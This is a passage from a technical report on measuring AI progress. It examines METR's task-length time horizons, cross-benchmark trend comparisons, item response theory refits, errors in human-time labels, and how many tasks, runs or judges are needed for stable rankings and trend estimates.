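A stricter test is to compare METR's trend with trends on suites that others built. If two suites sample the same kind of work and differ only by chance, their slopes should agree to within a few tens of percent. A larger gap suggests that the suites sample different kinds of work or measure task length differently.

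SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, covers similar subject matter to METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of under three months on it, shorter than on their own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the time labels, because OpenAI had collected estimates of how long each bug would take an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR times people who are new to the task.

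This difference can change the slope considerably. Suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to understand the code before starting. A five-minute repair then takes 35 minutes, and a four-hour repair takes four and a half hours. For the engineer who knows the code, the long repair takes 48 times as long as the short one, or 5.6 doublings. For the newcomer, it takes less than eight times as long, or 2.9 doublings. A model that progresses from the short repair to the long one therefore appears to improve almost twice as fast when tasks are measured by the engineer's time, although the tasks and the model's results are identical. Drawing more bugs from the same source would not remove the gap between the two slopes.

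METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks and a record of Tesla's self-driving software. Most of the benchmarks had estimated human times, and many had only an overall published score for each model. For these last, METR assumed a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

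| Kind of work | Examples | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | LiveCodeBench, GPQA, AIME | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

On this evidence, METR's software trend was in the middle of the first group, with horizons of around 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024.

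The range of two to six months within that group is too wide for chance alone to explain, but part of it comes from the method. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark take 30 minutes, and scores rise from 20% to 80%. If the assumed curve has a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, that rise implies 4.6 doublings of the horizon. If the true steepness is 1.2, the horizon doubled only 2.3 times, so the assumed curve makes progress look twice as fast as it was. METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. Success there depends much more strongly on task length than the assumed curve allows, and the approximate method gave a steeper trend than the method that uses separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems.

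On METR's own suite, the approximate horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. The method therefore seems good enough to identify large differences between domains, but not to determine whether mathematics is improving somewhat faster than programming.

The gap for operating computers is much larger than any of these errors. Those horizons are shorter than the first group's by a factor of 40 or more, which METR put at a lag of about two years, but they have improved at a similar rate. METR warned that its estimate for OSWorld was especially uncertain because it had only overall scores. One possible reason for the gap is poor tools for controlling the screen. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

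Self-driving is the clearest case of a different slope. Its rate of 0.6 doublings per year is about a fifth of the rate for a four-month doubling time. Resampling METR's software tasks could not plausibly produce that difference, but the Tesla estimate uses a separate method, so the exact ratio is doubtful.

In some domains the time horizon is not a meaningful measure. On a video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes correctly and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes. METR left such results out of its main comparison because questions about longer videos are not necessarily harder. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job also did not predict whether the model o1 could do it.

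The benchmarks do not cover a random sample of domains. METR thought it plausible that people build benchmarks where they expect progress within months, which would make progress on benchmarks faster than progress in general. The trends on nine benchmarks chosen this way could agree with one another and still all overstate the general rate of progress.

### The Epoch index and work inside AI companies

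The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The scale is not in minutes, so its slope can't be compared directly with METR's doubling time, but it can show whether progress sped up.

*METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 3.5 months for models since 2024, compared with the older figure of seven months. It considers whether METR's choice of tasks produced the acceleration, and reports that progress on the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks, also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. An accident in METR's selection of a few hundred tasks would be unlikely to show up in that index at the same time, so this is good evidence against task sampling as the main explanation for the faster trend.

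Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three metrics, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which makes the finding weaker evidence that AI sped up in general. AI companies have deliberately targeted these subjects, partly because a program can check the answers and the companies can use the results in training. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on a fourth metric, WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it might have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark.

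The index has since been used to look for a further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Such estimates depend on how certain each model's place on the scale is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI changed its statistical model to give better-justified uncertainties.

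Both METR's suite and the Epoch index consist of benchmark tasks, and results from work inside AI companies look very different. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used the index to extrapolate METR's 80% horizons to newer models. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

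Chance in METR's sampling of tasks cannot explain a factor of 33. Internal work is messier than a benchmark, and the companies' measurements differ from METR's in more than the choice of tasks. Requests that nobody could complete also lower an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible or too vague to satisfy, even the most capable model would not reach an 80% success rate at any length.

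The slower growth would matter more for the pace of progress than the difference in level, but the evidence for it covers only four months at one company. The slower growth also conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' finding that progress was similar on messier and cleaner tasks, although none of those tasks was as messy as research inside an AI company.

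## What statistical models of task difficulty change

An analyst can change a measured trend by fitting a different equation to the same results. METR's equation treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard, although a model may always solve one hour-long task and never solve another. Item response theory instead estimates each task's difficulty from the results.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

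Item response theory comes from school exams. A student's percentage score depends on which questions the examiner picked, so psychologists estimate an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question at the same time. With AI models in place of students, the version most common in educational testing since the 1960s is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s(t) × (A(m) − D(t))

Here p is the probability that model m succeeds at task t, A(m) is the model's ability and D(t) is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The multiplier s(t) is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If all tasks have the same discrimination, the equation is called a Rasch model.

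Abilities and difficulties have no natural unit, so METR ties them to human time. As Nguyen and Fithian describe it, the analyst first estimates the abilities and difficulties, then fits a curve that converts human time into difficulty, and finally finds the human time at which a model would have an even chance of success. That time is the model's 50% horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses only the first step, so its scale is not in minutes.

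Ability and difficulty in item response theory correspond to the model and task effects in generalizability theory. Item response theory estimates each effect, while generalizability theory estimates how widely the effects vary. An analyst can combine the two by treating task difficulties as random draws with a variance. The time humans take on a task explains part of that variance, and the rest makes a time horizon depend on which tasks the evaluator picked.

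A plain Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every AI model, so it has no term for model-by-task interactions such as Claude Opus 4.6's unusual strength at optimization tasks.

### Difficulty as a curve in human time

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in 79 families. Their baseline was METR's logistic curve with one change: all AI models share the same steepness. They then built two statistical models of their own. The first replaces the straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a smooth curve, f, that can bend but never fall. The second also allows for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length:

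D(t) = f(log₂ of human time) + family effect + task effect

Tasks in the same family share a family effect, and each task also has its own effect. The variance of both effects can change with human time, so difficulty may vary more or less among long tasks than among short ones.

The second statistical model also accounts for repeated runs mostly giving the same result. It gives each pairing of AI model and task its own success probability, which varies around the value p predicted from ability and difficulty. The variance of these probabilities is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same AI model at the same task. Chance differences between runs add a variance of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). The correlation ρ is therefore the share of the variance unexplained by ability and difficulty that comes from the interaction between AI model and task. If ρ were 0.5, six runs of one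 AI model at one task would give only about as much information about p as 1.7 independent runs.

Nguyen and Fithian judge the size of the family and task variances by comparing them with the variance in difficulty that human time explains. They count human time as a good predictor if it explains about half of the total variance or more, and find that it does well by this standard over the whole suite. But the remaining scatter is large. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, estimates a similar scatter and finds that a sizable proportion of tasks are as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

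The new statistical models also predict better than the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each equation to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. This tests whether an equation generalizes to new families of the same kind. Both of their statistical models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks.

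The gains were modest, and for most individual AI models they were too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the new curve differs most from a straight line because it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range it is close to straight.

### From 3 to 30 minutes, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

Both jumps multiply the horizon by ten, so they look the same on METR's chart, but they can be very different. Suppose, as an invented example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units inside it, and that each unit changes the log-odds of success by 0.7.

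| Jump in horizon | Doublings of human time | Gain in ability needed | Success rate at the longer length before the jump | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 units | 39% | 50% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units | 9% | 50% |

A model with a 3-minute horizon solves 39% of the 30-minute tasks, so it needs only a small improvement to reach a 30-minute horizon. If ability grew by three units a year, the first jump would take less than three months and the second would take 13 months. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted results show the same pattern. At every task length they plot, the success rates of models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons differ much less than other jumps of similar size would suggest.

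The flat stretch covers a good part of the recent trend, since 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2026 suite were below 30 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates for models in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps the same equation, so the intervals don't account for error from the choice of equation.

The flat stretch seems to have distorted the slope of METR's trend very little. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the abilities from their second statistical model to fit METR's scale, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This match was closer than the one between METR's horizons and the horizons from their own statistical model.

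Part of the reason is that a logistic fit with a shared steepness sets each model's estimated ability so that its predicted and actual weighted totals of successes match. The horizon is therefore a total score converted to minutes, and it depends on results across the whole suite, most of which lies outside the flat stretch. This makes the straight line on METR's chart good evidence that ability grew steadily, but weaker evidence that the length of task models could handle grew steadily in the years when horizons were a few minutes long.

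### How far the level moves

The choice of equation affects estimates for the newest models most, because the suite has so few long tasks. In March 2026, METR tried about ten alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, some used curves that approach 100% more slowly, and some assumed no curve and averaged results across tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

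These changes mostly go in the same direction because failures on trivial tasks have too much influence on the standard curve. A maximum-likelihood fit adds a penalty of −ln(p) for each result, where p is the probability that the curve assigned to that result. If a model fails a task at which the curve predicted 99.9% success, the penalty is 6.9, about ten times the penalty for failing a task predicted at 50%. Opus 4.6's few failures on easy tasks therefore made its curve too shallow, so it fell below 80% too early and below 50% too late.

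METR also tested the alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with a shared steepness, which Nguyen and Fithian later used as their baseline, gave the best predictions. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours instead of 12, so the headline figure was probably too high for that suite.

The human times add another error. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

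METR tried to correct for such errors with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The errors are unknown and can't be removed directly, so METR added more. It multiplied the task lengths by random errors of a realistic size, refitted the curves on 200 altered datasets for each amount of added error, and plotted how the horizon changed. It then extended that relationship back to zero error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 in hours. The uncorrected figures are worked back from METR's percentage changes.

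| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness for each model | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (borrowed from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The correction brings the four curves much closer together, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from errors in the task lengths. After the correction, dropping the public tasks matters more than the choice of curve. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

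Other errors in the human times make the horizons too short instead. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts in the November 2026 reanalysis, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. If that adjustment and METR's correction both apply in full to Opus 4.6, they largely cancel.

ErnestScribbler also accounted for uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons, including for tasks that only one or two people finished and tasks that no one did. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, so random errors in the times add little to the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Only a systematic error could move the horizons by as much as a factor of 2.3.

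### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The level is even less certain at an 80% success rate, where analysts also disagree about the definition. Moss distinguishes two definitions. The "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

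A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. In this example, half of all tasks are as hard as average tasks eight times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks one-eighth as long. Among 30-minute tasks, the model passes almost all of the easy half but only about 6% of the hard half, so its success rate on a random 30-minute task is about 53%. Random tasks would have to be as short as 6 minutes for the model to pass 80% of them. The 50% horizon is one hour for both average and random tasks, because the easy and hard halves balance at that length.

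Someone who wants to hand work to an AI model needs the marginal horizon, since nobody knows in advance which tasks will be unusually hard. Moss estimated that the marginal horizon was roughly a tenth of the typical one, and at first argued that METR had published typical horizons and so overstated what models could do reliably. METR staff replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, easy or hard, so its figures are closer to marginal ones. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons, but doubted that they matched either definition.

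For one of the newest models at the time, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's published one was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal one was 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had also calculated marginal horizons, which for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make his marginal horizon too short. Until someone separates those errors from the real differences, 80% horizons are too uncertain to rely on.

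The equation METR fits to each model's results can also distort the 80% horizon. As METR explained in January 2026, each curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve becomes shallower, which can shorten its 80% horizon.

### How far the slope moves

The same changes affect the slope much less. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are about 7.7 doublings apart. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours, as in the first row of the table, removes about 0.65 of a doubling. If GPT-4's horizon stayed the same, the doubling time between the two models would become 9% longer. The alternative curves and the correction for errors in human times produce largely the same reduction, not separate ones, so their effects cannot be added together.

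ErnestScribbler similarly found changes of under 10%. Moss's doubling time was also close to METR's, but Moss warns that the interval around it is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. In these analyses, errors in the level mostly affect the date of a forecast. If growth is steady, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays Moss's forecast for one-month tasks at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

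ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times of long tasks would be too short compared with those of short tasks, and progress would look slower than it was. For example, if the people on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as the people on the shortest, the top of the scale would be one doubling too low. The 6.5 doublings measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 could then be as many as 7.5, which would make the true doubling time up to 13% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. For most of the longest tasks, though, METR guessed the times, so the accuracy of those guesses matters more than the skill of the people.

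A different definition of the horizon can change the slope far more than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the success rate a model has to match falls with task length. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

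This measure is fragile because it depends on where the human and AI curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move that point very far. The title of a related discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, illustrates how far. The measure's proponent conceded there that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human results, but argued that stronger human results would delay the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. The 1.9 months is therefore a poor estimate of METR's doubling time, but it does illustrate that "the pace of progress" depends on what success rate people have in mind.

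### What shape the growth has

A constant doubling time assumes exponential growth. Moss fitted four growth shapes to the results on METR's 2026 suite. In one, ability grows steadily, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. Two others allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well and predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the expected dates, with 95% intervals in brackets, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year horizon with forecasts of automated coding.

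| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

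A short record makes these shapes hard to tell apart. Suppose the horizon rises by seven doublings in two and a half years. It could have grown at a steady 2.8 doublings a year, or its pace could have risen from 2.3 to 3.3. The two paths are furthest apart halfway through the period, when the gap is only 0.3 of a doubling, and the error in a single model's horizon is typically about half a doubling. Four years after the record ends, the accelerating path is 5.2 doublings ahead, a factor of about 37.

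A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to 2019 and that the more extreme shapes would not fit the early years. When Moss added the older results, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but no single smooth curve fitted a visible bend in the trend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The more recent doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues is just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The trend may be accelerating, but METR changed both the tasks and the AI models in between.

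Longer tasks may not settle the matter, because the link between human time and difficulty could bend again. Nguyen and Fithian note that it may not stay a straight line beyond the 30 hours that the 2026 suite covers. Difficulty might level off there because, Cotra argues, projects that take a person months usually break down into smaller pieces, much as a test of a hundred easy sums is really a hundred 30-second tasks. A model that can reliably do two weeks of work might then be able to make progress on projects of almost any length, though Cotra thinks this would probably not work fully, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. If difficulty does level off, horizons will rise sharply while ability grows no faster than before.

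## How many tasks a stable estimate needs

The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the claim it has to support, and some claims can't be supported by any number of tasks. Twenty tasks can be enough to rank systems that differ a lot, but estimating a doubling time to within 5% may take more than a thousand.

### Ranking systems

Rankings of fixed systems, each a model with its own scaffold, need the fewest tasks. All the error in such a ranking shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks, so a known reliability R with n tasks shows how many tasks would give another reliability, T:

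tasks needed = n × (1 − R)/R × T/(1 − T)

Hardy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.990 for systems on GAIA's 165 tasks. By this formula, about 15 tasks would give a reliability of 0.9. Across their nine benchmarks, the number of tasks needed ranges from 4 on SWE-bench Verified Mini to 72 on Online-Mind2Web. These numbers are probably too low, because they rely on the uncertain estimates of scaffold variance. With the frequentist estimates, Online-Mind2Web would need about 170 tasks.

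A reliability of 0.9 describes the ranking as a whole and is little help in judging whether two models with close scores really differ. In the invented benchmark with four runs per task, the smallest statistically significant gap between two scores is 1.96 × √(0.15/n), where n is the number of tasks. A gap of 10 percentage points needs about 60 tasks to be significant, 5 points needs 230 and 2 points needs 1,400. If the true gap were exactly the smallest significant one, the test would detect it only half the time.

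Hardy and colleagues also tested directly how few tasks would be enough. They drew a small number of tasks at random from each of the nine benchmarks, ranked the models on those tasks alone, and compared the result with the ranking from all the data. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation with the full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in a model's rank | Estimated cost saving |
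|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

The gains clearly diminish, but the test is lenient. The full ranking includes the sampled tasks, so some agreement is automatic, and AssistantBench has only 33 tasks to draw from. Most models also have scores on only some of the benchmarks. A model with scores mainly on easy ones could rank high in every sample for that reason alone.

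### Ranking models regardless of scaffold

Adding tasks soon stops helping to determine which model is better regardless of scaffold, because extra tasks do not reduce the model-by-scaffold interaction. The table shows how much unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability. The last column is a rough calculation from the published limits, assuming that they describe models tested with one scaffold each.

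| Benchmark | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks | Scaffolds per model needed for 0.8, even with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 23 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 4 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 2 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 1 |

The gain on τ-bench Airline, just under 0.10, is the largest of the nine. CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode already exceed 0.75, and none of the others can without more scaffolds. An evaluator could double Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks and learn almost nothing more about which model is better in general.

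Like the reliabilities themselves, these limits would be higher for a set of models that differed more in ability.

### When an AI judge does the scoring

Many benchmarks use another AI model, called a judge, to score open-ended work such as essays, because a program can't check an essay's quality the way it can check whether code passes its tests. A judge that favours a particular system can do so on every question, so adding questions may not remove the bias. A scaffold limits reliability in the same way.

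Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit using 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 model-prompt combinations on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three chat benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected because it separated systems well. Three judges were included mainly to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the results from the other six as the main ones.

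| Questions | Limit with one judge (six current judges) | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions | Limit with one judge (all nine) | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Selected set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

So one current judge can be good enough, depending on the questions. MT-Bench is borderline, since the 95% interval for its limit with current judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

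The number of questions needed rises steeply near the limit. When Anand used MT-Bench's scoring instructions, a single judge needed 77 questions to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78. It could not reach 0.80 however many questions it was given. Two judges reached 0.75 with 30 questions, and three reached 0.78.

Better instructions can raise the limit at no extra cost per judgment. MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for some subjects, raised it from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same questions, with the same systems and judges.

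Asking the judge which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, nearly removing it. That result comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every limit in the table. This method has its own bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can deal with that by showing each pair in both orders.

The reliability is high only because the 11 systems differ so much. By Anand's variance estimates, one judge could not reliably detect a difference in win rate of less than about 9 points, even with unlimited questions. The median improvement in the 53 published comparisons that Anand collected was smaller than that, at 7 points.

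METR's main suite mostly avoids this problem by using tasks that a program can score. If a trend depended on one judge, and that judge gave higher scores to the style of newer models, the slope would be too steep no matter how many tasks the suite had.

### Measuring an absolute score

An absolute score needs more tasks than a ranking because differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 86 medium-difficulty questions in GAIA. The model answered 54.2% correctly, with a 95% interval from 44.9% to 63.5%. Even after 5,504 runs, the margin is more than 9 points either way, almost entirely because there are only 86 questions.

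With the same variance between questions, an interval of 5 points either way would take about 290 questions, and one of 2 points about 1,800. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats all the runs as independent, but here it would produce an interval of only 1.3 points either way, which is far too narrow.

Measuring high success rates takes an especially large number of tasks. METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, partly because this would require many more tasks. To establish at 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at least 99%, the model would have to pass about 300 unrelated tasks of similar length without a failure. If more than 1% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score below 99%.

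These figures apply to one system. Hardy and colleagues found near-zero absolute reliability on several benchmarks for estimates of a model's ability regardless of scaffold. Adding tasks hardly improves that reliability, because changing the scaffold can raise or lower every score.

### More tasks or more runs?

Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each would give a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Random variation between runs of the same task contributes the same variance however the 400 runs are split, so only the number of tasks affects the standard error. Running 400 tasks once each would reduce it by another 47%.

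Their example assumes that differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as chance variation between runs. The ratio never exceeds 3.4 in their results, but this hardly affects the conclusion, since a ratio of 3 still gives a 67% reduction.

The calculation leaves out the cost of making tasks. If creating a task costs C, a run costs c and the evaluator will test M models, the best number of runs per task is roughly

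√(C/(M × c) × luck of the runs / differences between tasks)

METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people for the original 170 tasks, or nearly $900 per task, according to a co-author of its paper. With ten models, an assumed cost of $20 per run and a variance ratio of 3, the best number of runs per task is about one for each model. For the very long tasks that METR now needs, human timings alone could cost $20,000 per task. The best number is then about six, which is how many METR uses, so repeating runs is reasonable when tasks are that expensive.

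Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent a system is. This is the share of the variance in its results that comes from differences between tasks, so it is high when the system nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. They found that the estimate settles after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks but takes 32 or more on complex reasoning. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64.

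Much of that fall seems to come from the paper's formula. With few runs, luck makes the task averages look more spread out than they are, and the formula does not subtract this extra spread. For GPT-4o on the medium questions, this alone would raise the value from 0.662 with 64 runs to about 0.71 with two, and the paper reports 0.706. With a corrected formula, the estimate would probably settle after fewer runs. These run counts are for measuring consistency, and measuring an average score takes far fewer.

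### Estimating a trend

METR's published intervals give a rough idea of how many tasks a stable estimate of a trend needs. For the doubling time since 2023, the 95% interval extended about 25% either way with 170 tasks and 20% with 228. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the larger suite should have narrowed the interval to about 22% either way, close to the observed 20%.

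The next table extends this rule. The calculation is this report's, not METR's. The second and third columns are for a record of 2.7 years, the time between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is for a record of one year.

| 95% interval for the doubling time | Tasks for a 2.7-year record | Task families | Tasks for a one-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 228 | 79 | 1,700 |
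| ±10% | 910 | 320 | 6,600 |
| ±5% | 3,600 | 1,300 | 27,000 |

METR's suite is therefore large enough to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven months, but not from one of three and a half. Halving the error would take four times as many tasks, spread across four times as many families. Adding the same number of tasks to the existing 79 families would help much less.

The close match with the square-root rule may be partly luck. METR tested 33 models on the old suite and only 14 on the new one, and fewer models can make a slope less certain. But the new suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, which should reduce the uncertainty more than a general increase in tasks would. Two suites are too few to show how much each of these opposing changes contributed.

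The table also leaves out the models' scatter around the trend, which more tasks cannot reduce. The last column is based on the assumption that the slope's error is inversely proportional to the length of the record. That assumption is too pessimistic if some of the error comes from tasks on which progress is unusually fast or slow, because that part of the error does not depend on the record's length.

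An exchange below *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how much the length of the record matters. The contributor had refitted METR's trend using only the 32 of its 170 tasks that METR had kept fully private. One of the METR paper's authors replied that having fewer tasks would widen the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. All 32 tasks were also too hard for models before GPT-4, which cut the record from six years to two and multiplied the slope's error by another factor of three, making it 6.9 times as large in total.

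In some bootstrap resamples of those tasks, horizons got shorter over time. Based on the 2024 and 2025 trend, the 80% interval for the date when horizons reach one month ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

By the same arithmetic, making the record three times as long steadies the estimate as much as using nine times as many tasks. METR created the very short SWAA tasks to lengthen the record. Another METR researcher described an early version of the chart that lacked these tasks and used models released within six months of each other. Projecting that trend 12 months ahead gave a 95% interval from 30 minutes to two years.

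But a long record averages over any change in pace. Testing whether progress sped up in the past year requires a short record, which would need far more tasks than METR has.

### Tasks near a model's limit

The author's factor of 2.3 assumes that all tasks are equally informative, but for any particular model they are not. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a typical success curve, with a steepness of 0.6 per doubling of task length, if a 12-hour task provides 1 unit of information about the horizon, a one-hour task provides about 0.37, a one-minute task 0.013 and a ten-second task 0.003. At ten seconds each, all 66 SWAA tasks together would provide less information about this model's horizon than one 12-hour task.

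Removing the easy tasks therefore hurts the estimates for recent models less than the factor of 2.3 suggests, but it makes it impossible to estimate a horizon for the oldest models, which fail all the remaining tasks. Estimating a trend requires enough tasks near the limit of what each model can do, especially for the models at the two ends of the trend line.

Enlarging METR's suite also narrowed the intervals unevenly. By the square-root rule, 34% more tasks should make every model's interval 14% narrower on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.5's interval became 40% narrower and o3's about 19% narrower, while the intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the first version of GPT-4 barely changed. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of these models, so the added long tasks helped it most. GPT-5's result is harder to explain, since its horizon was also well over an hour.

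Task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes are less useful for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little with length in that range, so a small error in a model's estimated ability becomes a large error in human time. If difficulty rises a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, as in the earlier invented example, the error is five times as large, and reducing it to the usual size would take about 25 times as many tasks.

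Random errors in the human times further increase the number of tasks needed. ErnestScribbler attributed 14% wider intervals to these errors, which would take about 30% more tasks to offset. Adding tasks timed in the same way would not correct a systematic error.

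## How task suites should be sampled

The formulas and the bootstrap both treat the tasks in a suite as random draws from a larger population, but benchmark builders don't choose tasks at random. They pick tasks that they can afford to make, that a program can score and that current models can't quite do. If those choices bias the trend, the calculated error doesn't include that bias, and adding more tasks picked the same way won't correct it.

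### How selection can bias a trend

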